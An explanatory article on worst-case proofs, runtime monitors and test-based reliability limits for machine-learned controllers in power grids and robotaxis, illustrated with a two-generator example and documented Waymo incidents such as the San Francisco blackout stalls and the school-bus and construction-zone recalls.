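# Worst-case guarantees and runtime monitors for machine-learned controllers in roads, power and transport

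## Learned controllers and the terms used to judge them

A controller is a device or program that reads the state of a physical system and chooses what the system should do next. For example, a thermostat reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it reads next. The controller and the physical system form a closed loop because each acts on the other over time. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns readings into actions. In a learned controller, the rule is usually a neural network, and a training procedure fits it to data or to trial runs.

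Learned controllers are attractive where nobody knows how to write the rule down, as in city driving, or where the written rule takes too long to compute, as in finding the cheapest way to run a large power grid. But nobody can work out what a network with thousands of fitted numbers will do just by looking at it, as they can with a thermostat. A controller that steers a car or sets a power station's output may meet a situation that its designers never tried, and the damage it can do there has little to do with how well it performs on an ordinary day. Engineers mainly deal with this either by proving before deployment that the controller stays within limits in every situation of a stated kind, or by attaching a second component that watches the controller in operation and raises an alarm.

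### A network that sets generator output

Suppose two generators supply a town. Generator A is cheaper than generator B but can deliver at most 100 megawatts (MW). The sensible rule is to run A up to its limit and use B for the rest of the demand.

A neural network can express this rule. It consists of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Two neurons are enough for the town. With demand d in megawatts,

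$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.0\,d - 100),$$

and the network sets A to h₁ − h₂ and B to h₂. At a demand of 130 MW the activations are 130 and 30, so A runs at 100 MW and B at 30 MW. Below 100 MW the second neuron gives zero and A carries everything.

Real grids need bigger networks. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate the optimisation that finds the cheapest generator settings within the limits on generators, voltages and power lines. Their smallest test grid has 57 buses (the nodes where lines, loads and generators meet), 42 loads and seven generators. One of their designs takes the demand at every load and returns a power setting and a voltage setting for each generator. It has three layers of 75 neurons, with 11,250 weights between those layers alone. On this grid, it reached a full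 answer 40 times faster than the conventional solver, with a cost optimality of 97.3%.

### Two ways of training

Giraud and colleagues trained by copying. They drew 55,000 demand patterns, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, and took an optimiser's solution as the right answer for each. They used 40,000 patterns for training and kept 5,000 aside for the final test (the rest served for validation). Training then adjusts the weights θ to shrink the mean squared error

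$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where x is a demand pattern, y the optimiser's answer and f the network. At each step the procedure computes the gradient, meaning how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Giraud and colleagues also added a penalty for breaking a limit at any of the training points.

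In reinforcement learning, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. For the two generators, the reward could be the negative of the fuel cost, minus a large penalty whenever A exceeds 100 MW. The method needs no examples of correct actions, so it suits driving, where no optimiser can supply the correct steering. The robotaxi company Waymo combines the two methods, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that fit on the car's computer, and it also trains the driving model with rewards and penalties in simulation.

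Both methods usually optimize an average, one over training examples and the other over trial runs. A mistake that occurs only on rare inputs has little effect on either average.

### Where learned controllers are in charge

Robotaxis are the clearest case of learned controllers operating autonomously in public. In late October 2026, Waymo reported serving 15 metropolitan areas and providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, has carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). The International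 Energy Agency puts the world fleet at about 8,000 vehicles in 20 cities, mostly in the United States and China, according to a Greek news report (Dnews, *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*).

Companies differ in how much of the driving is learned. At Waymo, a learned model proposes the car's path and a separate layer checks it. Some rivals rely on a single "end-to-end" network, which in its pure form turns camera pixels into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that this design introduces risks. He was talking about his competitors, but the design does matter for monitoring, because a checker has less information to use when the network produces no explicit list of the objects around the car.

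About half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had driver assistance that could steer, accelerate and brake while the driver watched the road, according to the same International Energy Agency figures in Dnews. Not all of these systems are learned, and all of them rely on the driver as the safeguard in bad situations.

Power grids are further behind. In one cautious arrangement, a learned agent suggests a remedy for an overloaded line, such as rerouting power by switching, and the human operator decides whether to use it. Marot, Donnot and colleagues, a group that includes the artificial-intelligence laboratory of the French grid operator RTE, called artificial agents promising for computing such remedies in real time in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2022). Using a neural network to set generator output directly is still research. Giraud and colleagues tested on benchmark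 grids, and they list safe deployment in real-time control as an aim of future work. Using learned controllers to regulate voltage and frequency continuously is also still research. *Learning to control in power systems* examines four safety problems that arise when grid operation relies on learning, and draws on case studies in frequency regulation and in the control of local distribution networks. Work on learned traffic-signal timing and train control also consists largely of simulation studies.

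### Safety properties, domains and worst cases

If training in the two-generator example ended slightly off target, so that the second neuron computed ReLU(0.9d − 90) instead of ReLU(d − 100), nothing would change while demand stayed below 100 MW. Above that, B would supply only nine tenths of the excess and A would supply the rest, which would put A over its limit. A would run at 101 MW when demand was 110 MW and at 105 MW when demand was 150 MW.

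A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen, here that A's output exceeds 100 MW. The operating domain is the stated set of inputs and conditions over which someone claims a guarantee, such as every demand from 0 to 150 MW. A test over typical cases measures average performance. If demand stays below 100 MW in 980 of 1,000 test hours and reaches 110 MW in the other 20, the average violation is 0.02 MW and the largest in the test is 1 MW. The worst case over the domain is a 5 MW violation, at a demand that did not occur in the test.

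A worst-case guarantee is a proof that covers the whole domain. In the notation of Giraud and colleagues, the ideal is

$$f_\theta(x) \in \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

where 𝒳 is the operating domain and ℱ the set of outputs that respect every limit. Where that fails, a proof can still cap the size of the violation. Such a cap is a verified bound, and it may lie well above the true worst case. For the faulty network a crude calculation could take h₁ at its highest (150) together with h₂ at its lowest (0), although no single demand produces both, and would certify only that A overshoots by at most 50 MW. That statement is true, and ten times too pessimistic.

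The same gap appears on the 57-bus network, which is a realistic size. In the version trained without any penalty on worst cases, the largest violation of a generator's power limit among the 5,000 test patterns was 0.00 per unit (pu, a quantity divided by a fixed base value). The verified bound over the full domain was 2.37 pu. On the 100 MW base that is usual for such test grids, this would be 237 MW, against a nominal load of 1,250 MW for the whole grid. The true worst case lies between 0.00 and 2.37 pu. Giraud and colleagues gave the search 100 seconds per bound on this grid and think more computing time could tighten their larger bounds.

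All these figures depend on the domain. If the town's demand can reach 200 MW, the same faulty network overshoots by 10 MW, and a proof for demands up to 150 MW does not cover that case. Carmakers call the operating domain the "operational design domain", a heading in Waymo's safety report (2020), and they change it over time. At the end of October 2026, Waymo was expanding its service areas by nearly 250 square miles within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to the company's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways, but they can still drive on surface streets (Los Angeles Times, *California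 DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

Waymo's published safety record measures average performance. Over 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so even if every figure is right, this comparison could not have settled the regulator's question.

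### Proof before deployment, monitoring in operation

A worst-case proof covers every point of the domain before the controller runs, including points that no test reached. It depends on a wide enough domain and correct equations for the physical system. Operating conditions can also drift away from training conditions, which engineers call distribution shift, and may leave the proven domain.

A monitor is a separate component that watches the controller in operation and checks each case as it arises. If it raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, either a simpler controller or a safe action. For the two generators, a monitor could check that demand is between 0 and 150 MW and that A's setting is at most 100 MW. If either check failed, the engineer's original rule would take over. For a robotaxi, the fallback is typically a safe stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition".

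Capping A at 100 MW instead of using the alarm would leave the town 5 MW short at a demand of 150 MW, because the faulty network would then deliver only 145 MW in total. Giraud and colleagues draw a related distinction between a generator's setting, which an operator can clamp, and the voltages and line currents across the grid, which follow from physics and can't be clamped.

Waymo's validation layer is a monitor of this kind in commercial service. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it checks every path the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as "AI-based" too, which raises the question of how the layer itself is checked. The post gives no figure for how often it misses a bad path.

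*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors for networks that interpret camera and laser data. It treats them as a complement to rigorous offline testing, which cannot cover every unusual case, and sorts them by whether they observe the network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. For controllers, it is enough to distinguish black-box from white-box monitors. A black-box monitor observes only the controller's inputs, its outputs and the effects on the physical system. A white-box monitor reads the controller's internal state, such as activations or gradients. In the town, a black-box monitor would see the demand, the two generator settings and perhaps the current in the lines, while a white-box monitor would also see h₂. Some methods are hard to classify, and Waymo's layer may be one of them, since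 the company writes that its model also produces signals for checking the proposed path.

Any monitor can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which is a false alarm, or raise no alarm when there is a failure, which is a missed failure. Most monitors produce a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold can catch more failures but can also cause more false alarms. Suppose a monitor gives two failures the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cases the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.35 catches both failures but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.7 avoids the false alarm but misses one failure.

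Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs of a failure and a normal case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

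## Why good average performance is not enough

Waymo's crash rates and the clean test of the 57-bus network are both evidence about typical conditions. The argument for demanding more than that has five premises, which hold better for some controllers than for others.

### The argument for worst-case assurance

A test set mostly contains ordinary conditions. A network can reach 99% accuracy on a test set that lacks the critical cases, according to a 2022 article on neural networks for grids in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine. Drawing more samples may not help much. Suppose a tester draws the demand at 42 loads independently and uniformly between 60% and 100% of nominal. The chance that every load is above 90% is (1/4)⁴², or about 5 in 10²⁶, so no test set of practical size will contain that pattern. But real loads rise together on a cold evening, when the lines are also closest to their limits.

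Some rare failures do irreversible harm. In an average, a hundred overloads of 1 MW count as much as one of 100 MW. The small ones may do little more than wear out equipment, but the large one can trip a line, push its power onto neighbouring lines and start a cascade that ends in a blackout. On roads, the irreversible harm is a death or serious injury.

Many copies of one controller can also fail together. Cars with the same software will probably all make the same mistake at a confusing junction, whereas human drivers will make different ones. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day, and a day with 20 failures almost never happens. If every failure has the same cause, all 1,000 cars fail on the same day, and none fail on the other 999 days out of 1,000. The average is one failed car per day in both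 cases. A milder version of this happened in December 2025, when a blackout in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at the same time.

Using different software in each copy helps, but the copies can still fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are hard for every version, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would both fail on one in 100 million if their failures were independent, but in experiments with separately written programs the gain was much smaller. A controller and its monitor may also fail on the same inputs.

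Conditions can also change after testing. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A car can drive a stretch of freeway safely for months before roadworks begin there. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use test results from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because they had no measure of how much an environment stresses a program.

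The last premise is that someone may choose the inputs. An attacker who can falsify meter readings or put an object in front of a camera will look for inputs on which the controller fails, so it doesn't help that those inputs are rare in normal operation.

### Expected loss and maximum loss

Let ℓ(x, f(x)) be the loss when the controller f meets situation x, for example the number of megawatts by which it breaks a limit. Let D be the distribution of situations in training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that solve

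$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\bigl[\ell(x, f_\theta(x))\bigr],$$

while worst-case design looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \ell(x, f_\theta(x)).$$

The expected loss depends on how often each situation occurs, while the maximum loss depends only on which situations belong to the operating domain 𝒳. An attacker who can choose any x in 𝒳 can cause that maximum loss.

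A controller can perform well on average and terribly in the worst case. In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) simulated a microgrid, a small local grid in which the controller ran a storage device and a solar inverter. Their loss combined how far the system strayed from its target with how much control effort it took, so lower was better. A linear controller with a proof of stability had an average loss of 0.73, and an ordinary trained network had 0.60. Donti and colleagues then searched for the disturbance within the allowed size that raised each controller's loss the most. The linear controller's loss rose to 0.99. The network became unstable, which in these experiments meant a loss orders of magnitude larger than that of other methods.

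An intermediate goal is to limit the probability of failure, so that P(ℓ > 0) ≤ ε for some small ε. The obvious way to show that a controller meets this limit is to test it.

### What clean tests can show

If a controller fails with probability p on each input, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

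$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0006 per decision. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it could still fail about 0.17 times a day, or roughly once every six days. The true rate may be far lower, but 5,000 tests are too few to show it. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten years would take about 3.2 million tests without a failure.

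The calculation assumes that test inputs resemble those in operation. It limits how often failures happen, but not how large they can be. Decisions five minutes apart are also similar, so a controller that gets one wrong may well get the next ten wrong.

Targets for life-critical software are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one computer on test and 114 years with 10,000. They thought that test budgets rarely allow more than ten computers.

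Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the other side, by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To conclude that the median time to failure is 10⁹ hours, the observer would need to see 10⁹ hours without a failure, or already have strong evidence from another source.

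Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem, because the frequent faults turn up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure records of six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Such extrapolation is doubtful for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one failure changes weights that affect other inputs and may create a new failure.

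There is an exception for slow systems that a tester can run fast, and it matters for grids. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

$$D_t \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P},$$

where R is the test time per input, K the number of inputs per unit of time in real operation, t the length of the mission and P the allowed probability of failure. With R at 0.1 seconds, a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years, and a system that takes one input a day needs 1.32 years. By the same formula, a network that sets generator output every five minutes would need about 380 years on one computer, or between four and five months on a thousand. Butler and Finelli thought the exception of little use for real-time systems, since slower ones usually take longer to compute each answer. A small neural network does not.

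In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their own paper and agreed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt would then be about the test set-up and the procedure that judges each answer. For a network that sets generators, the weak point would be how closely the simulated demand patterns resemble real ones.

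Cars are closer to the flight controller. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the clean-test formula to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse.

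Other estimates of the miles needed to show an improvement over human drivers also run to billions. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 30 billion miles from Mobileye and 5 billion from Volvo, for improvements of different sizes. It criticises all of these calculations, including RAND's, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. RAND's figure of 275 million miles does not depend on that approximation.

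Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to this number, but they don't settle the question for deaths, because at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell, and was hit by another car, according to the Arizona report. Counting that death, regardless of who was at fault, raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software over time, so no single version drove all 271.3 million miles.

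### Worst-case rules already in use

Grid operators plan for the loss of any one component. Under this N-1 rule, which the European Union's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission sets out in law, the remaining components must carry the new flows within operating limits. For example, two 100 MW lines can bring 150 MW to a town when both are working. If one trips, the other has to carry all 150 MW, so unless a fast remedy is available, the operator may send only 100 MW over the pair, even if the lines almost never trip.

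N-1 covers a limited list of events, though. Two unrelated losses at the same moment usually fall outside it. A fault that appeared at once in every substation running the same learned controller would also fall outside it, unless the operator had added that fault to the list.

Railway engineers design equipment so that a fault leads to a safe state. In a track circuit, a current through the rails holds up a relay, and the signal can show green only while the relay is up. A train's axles short the circuit, which drops the relay and turns the signal red. A broken wire or a dead battery does the same, so the designer does not need to know how often wires break. This works because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state, and neither does a power grid, since switching it off causes a blackout.

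Aviation combines a worst-case rule with a target rate. Certification rules for large aeroplanes forbid designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, is catastrophic. They also require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which in practice means fewer than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. At that limit, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a given system has roughly a one-in-ten chance of causing one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

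The 10⁻⁹ target does not suit software well. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it excludes software faults, and DO-178B, the aviation software guidance at the time, dealt with development practice instead. In 2011 they repeated their unflattering paraphrase of this position, saying that regulators demand a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, certify by an insufficient method. Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature.

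The EU's AI Act (2024) applies directly to learned controllers. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in managing road traffic or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers must run a risk-management process, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. They must also test against "probabilistic" thresholds set in advance, so the Act does not require a worst-case proof.

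These duties were to begin in August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to traffic and electricity systems, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products. Robotaxis mostly come under vehicle-approval law.

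### The objection that no domain covers everything

A proof covers only the inputs and equations it includes. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about formal proofs of software, which apply to a description of the product and its surroundings, though the real surroundings may differ. The problem is severe for driving because nobody has a list of variables whose ranges would cover every street scene, and the set of all possible camera images is almost entirely noise.

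However, testing also leaves a gap outside the tested conditions, as well as gaps between the tested points. A simple monitor can check whether the system is still within a stated domain, such as the demand range in the two-generator town, but the operator cannot tell from 5,000 clean tests when their results stop applying.

Proving a property over a whole range of inputs works well in a grid, since most inputs are measured quantities with known ranges. An engineer who expects 150 MW can add a margin by proving the property up to 200 MW. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such margins work for software, because software fails on odd combinations of events, not just under heavy load. A proof over every combination of inputs in the domain addresses that doubt, at least for the variables it includes. On roads, engineers can prove narrower properties, such as that the planned path keeps a braking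 distance from every detected object, but the proof doesn't cover objects the car fails to detect.

### The objection from cost and probability

Worst-case design can make a controller perform worse in ordinary conditions. On the microgrid, the provably stable linear controller had a 22% higher average loss than the ordinary network. Donti and colleagues closed nearly all of this gap by using a network and replacing any action that could break the stability condition with the nearest one guaranteed to satisfy it. The guarded network had an average loss of 0.61, against 0.60 without the guard, and stayed stable under the worst disturbance they found.

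The microgrid was a favourable case. On a synthetic test system, the guarded network's average loss was 69, compared with 16 for the unguarded network and 253 for the stable linear controller. The guarantee also covered only stability. Under the worst disturbance found on the microgrid, the guarded network's loss was 7.68, compared with 0.99 for the linear controller. How much a guarantee worsens average performance therefore depends on the system, and an engineer has to prove the property that matters.

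A related objection is that a low enough probability of failure is enough. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that ignoring such numbers may mean missing chances to reduce risk. He also thinks quantifying reliability is unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini go further and hold that probability is the right language for all safety claims because all of them are uncertain, including proofs, whose assumptions may be false.

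In practice, engineers guard against the worst case among events they consider credible. Even the N-1 rule for power grids leaves out most double failures because they are improbable. A failure rate is a sensible target where people can tolerate occasional failures and tests can show the rate, but not where the tolerable rate is too low to show by testing. It also means little when an attacker picks the inputs, because the attacker then determines how often the bad ones occur.

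### The objection that a better average saves lives now

Waymo's reported rate of serious-injury crashes is 95% lower than that of average human drivers, or 55 fewer crashes over the same distance. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were down by 82%. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's September figures, which show 841 fewer crashes with any injury. The serious-injury numbers imply about three crashes where some 58 would have been expected. Three is a small count, but it would be unlikely even if the true average were as high as nine, so chance cannot explain the gap.

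The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, found something similar in an independent study. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This difference varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

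If these figures are roughly correct, keeping Waymo's cars off city streets until someone had proved them safe in every situation would have led to hundreds more injury crashes. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) raise the same trade-off, asking how to weigh small short-term risks against larger long-term gains. The objection succeeds as an argument against demanding full proof before any deployment.

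Good average performance does not remove the reasons to worry about the worst case. If a shared fault caused injury crashes in one in ten of the world's roughly 8,000 robotaxis on the same day, the 800 crashes would be nearly as many as Waymo says it has avoided so far. The crash record contains no such day and gives little idea of how likely one is. Regulators can also act on evidence about both average performance and the worst case, as California did when it limited its restrictions on Waymo to freeways.

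### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The argument against relying on average performance is strongest when failures are shared or can spread. A controller that sets generator output can overload distant lines on a connected grid with a single bad setting, and years of cheap electricity do not help the operator absorb a blackout. A software update that reaches a whole robotaxi fleet overnight carries the same kind of risk. The argument is weaker for ordinary crashes of individual cars. Each can be fatal, but they are largely independent, so the average over many miles is a useful guide to the total harm.

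The case for worst-case guarantees is weakest when harms are small and independent. If a learned traffic signal times one junction badly, some drivers wait an extra minute, but over thousands of junctions the total delay stays close to its average. A city engineer can reasonably choose the controller with the lowest average delay and require proof only that two conflicting directions never get a green light together.

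## How learned controllers have failed outside the average case

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they have also blocked firefighters, passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes. Few of these incidents involved a collision, so they barely affect the company's crash rate. The public record of them is detailed because American carmakers must explain recalls to the federal regulator and California's regulator questioned Waymo about the worst day. The evidence for power grids comes from simulation, where researchers have deliberately made learned agents fail.

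### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. It usually proceeds by itself, but sometimes it requests confirmation from a remote human assistant that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

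In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that some signals were out by noon but that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. It reported that at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service about ten minutes later.

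The company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026. A fairly small rise in demand can make a help desk like this go from working well to failing. Suppose all 70 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 70 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, a car typically waits a few seconds at most. If 75 arrive, the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an assistant.

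Stopped cars then hold up other cars. Some robotaxis in that evening's pictures were blocking others, according to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat every car as independent.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. That leaves about 63 retrievals, which matches the "at least 63" in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing. The summary also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

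Waymo objects that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion or waiting behind another vehicle, and the company says only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. But even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four successful crossings for each stop, so they could have scored respectably on a test that graded each crossing separately.

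At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests that had stalled the cars.

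Waymo has not publicly identified the software component responsible. In its filing, Waymo says the cars can recognise inactive signals in most contexts, but does not explain what makes a car ask for confirmation. The trigger could be low confidence from the network that reads traffic lights, an uncertain prediction about crossing traffic, or a rule written by an engineer. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation procedure early on as a precaution, which suggests that a written rule played some part. If so, the learned driving model may have worked as intended, with the failure in a safeguard that Waymo had designed for a smaller fleet.

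Waymo at first declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released both three weeks after claiming confidentiality. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet size.

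Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also tell its cars that a whole region has lost power. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, a Waymo product director said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check at junctions where the car would previously have been unsure. The safety of this change therefore depends on how often the assistants used to tell cars not to go.

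### School buses, roadworks and floodwater

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, publishes a report for each recall. The manufacturer supplies the explanation of the cause, so the causes below are Waymo's own account.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it before the arm had gone back in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and traces the behaviour to a software release dated August 20, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. The cars already had a feature that kept them from impeding buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified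 a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo recorded the first known case through field monitoring on September 22. By November 14, this behaviour had led to 12 citations but no collisions. Waymo wrote a correction in October and installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The citations may understate how often cars passed school buses for any reason. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, sent Waymo a message that referred to a letter listing 19 documented violations of Texas and Austin law.

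Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the correction, so either it was incomplete or there was another cause. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the correction had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. However, the cars had driven for about two months with the fault and then for about a year with the correction, so the correction may have made violations rarer.

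The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 dated events. On April 11, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Independent failures would almost never cluster like this, so cars with the same software probably met the same or similar closures.

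According to the report, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of it, or both. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. The May events followed within a month. Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. Freeway driving began to resume on June 25.

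In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This was one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban. Waymo then stopped freeway operations throughout the United States and filed another recall for closed lanes, although it did not yet have a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A separate recall, filed the same day, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

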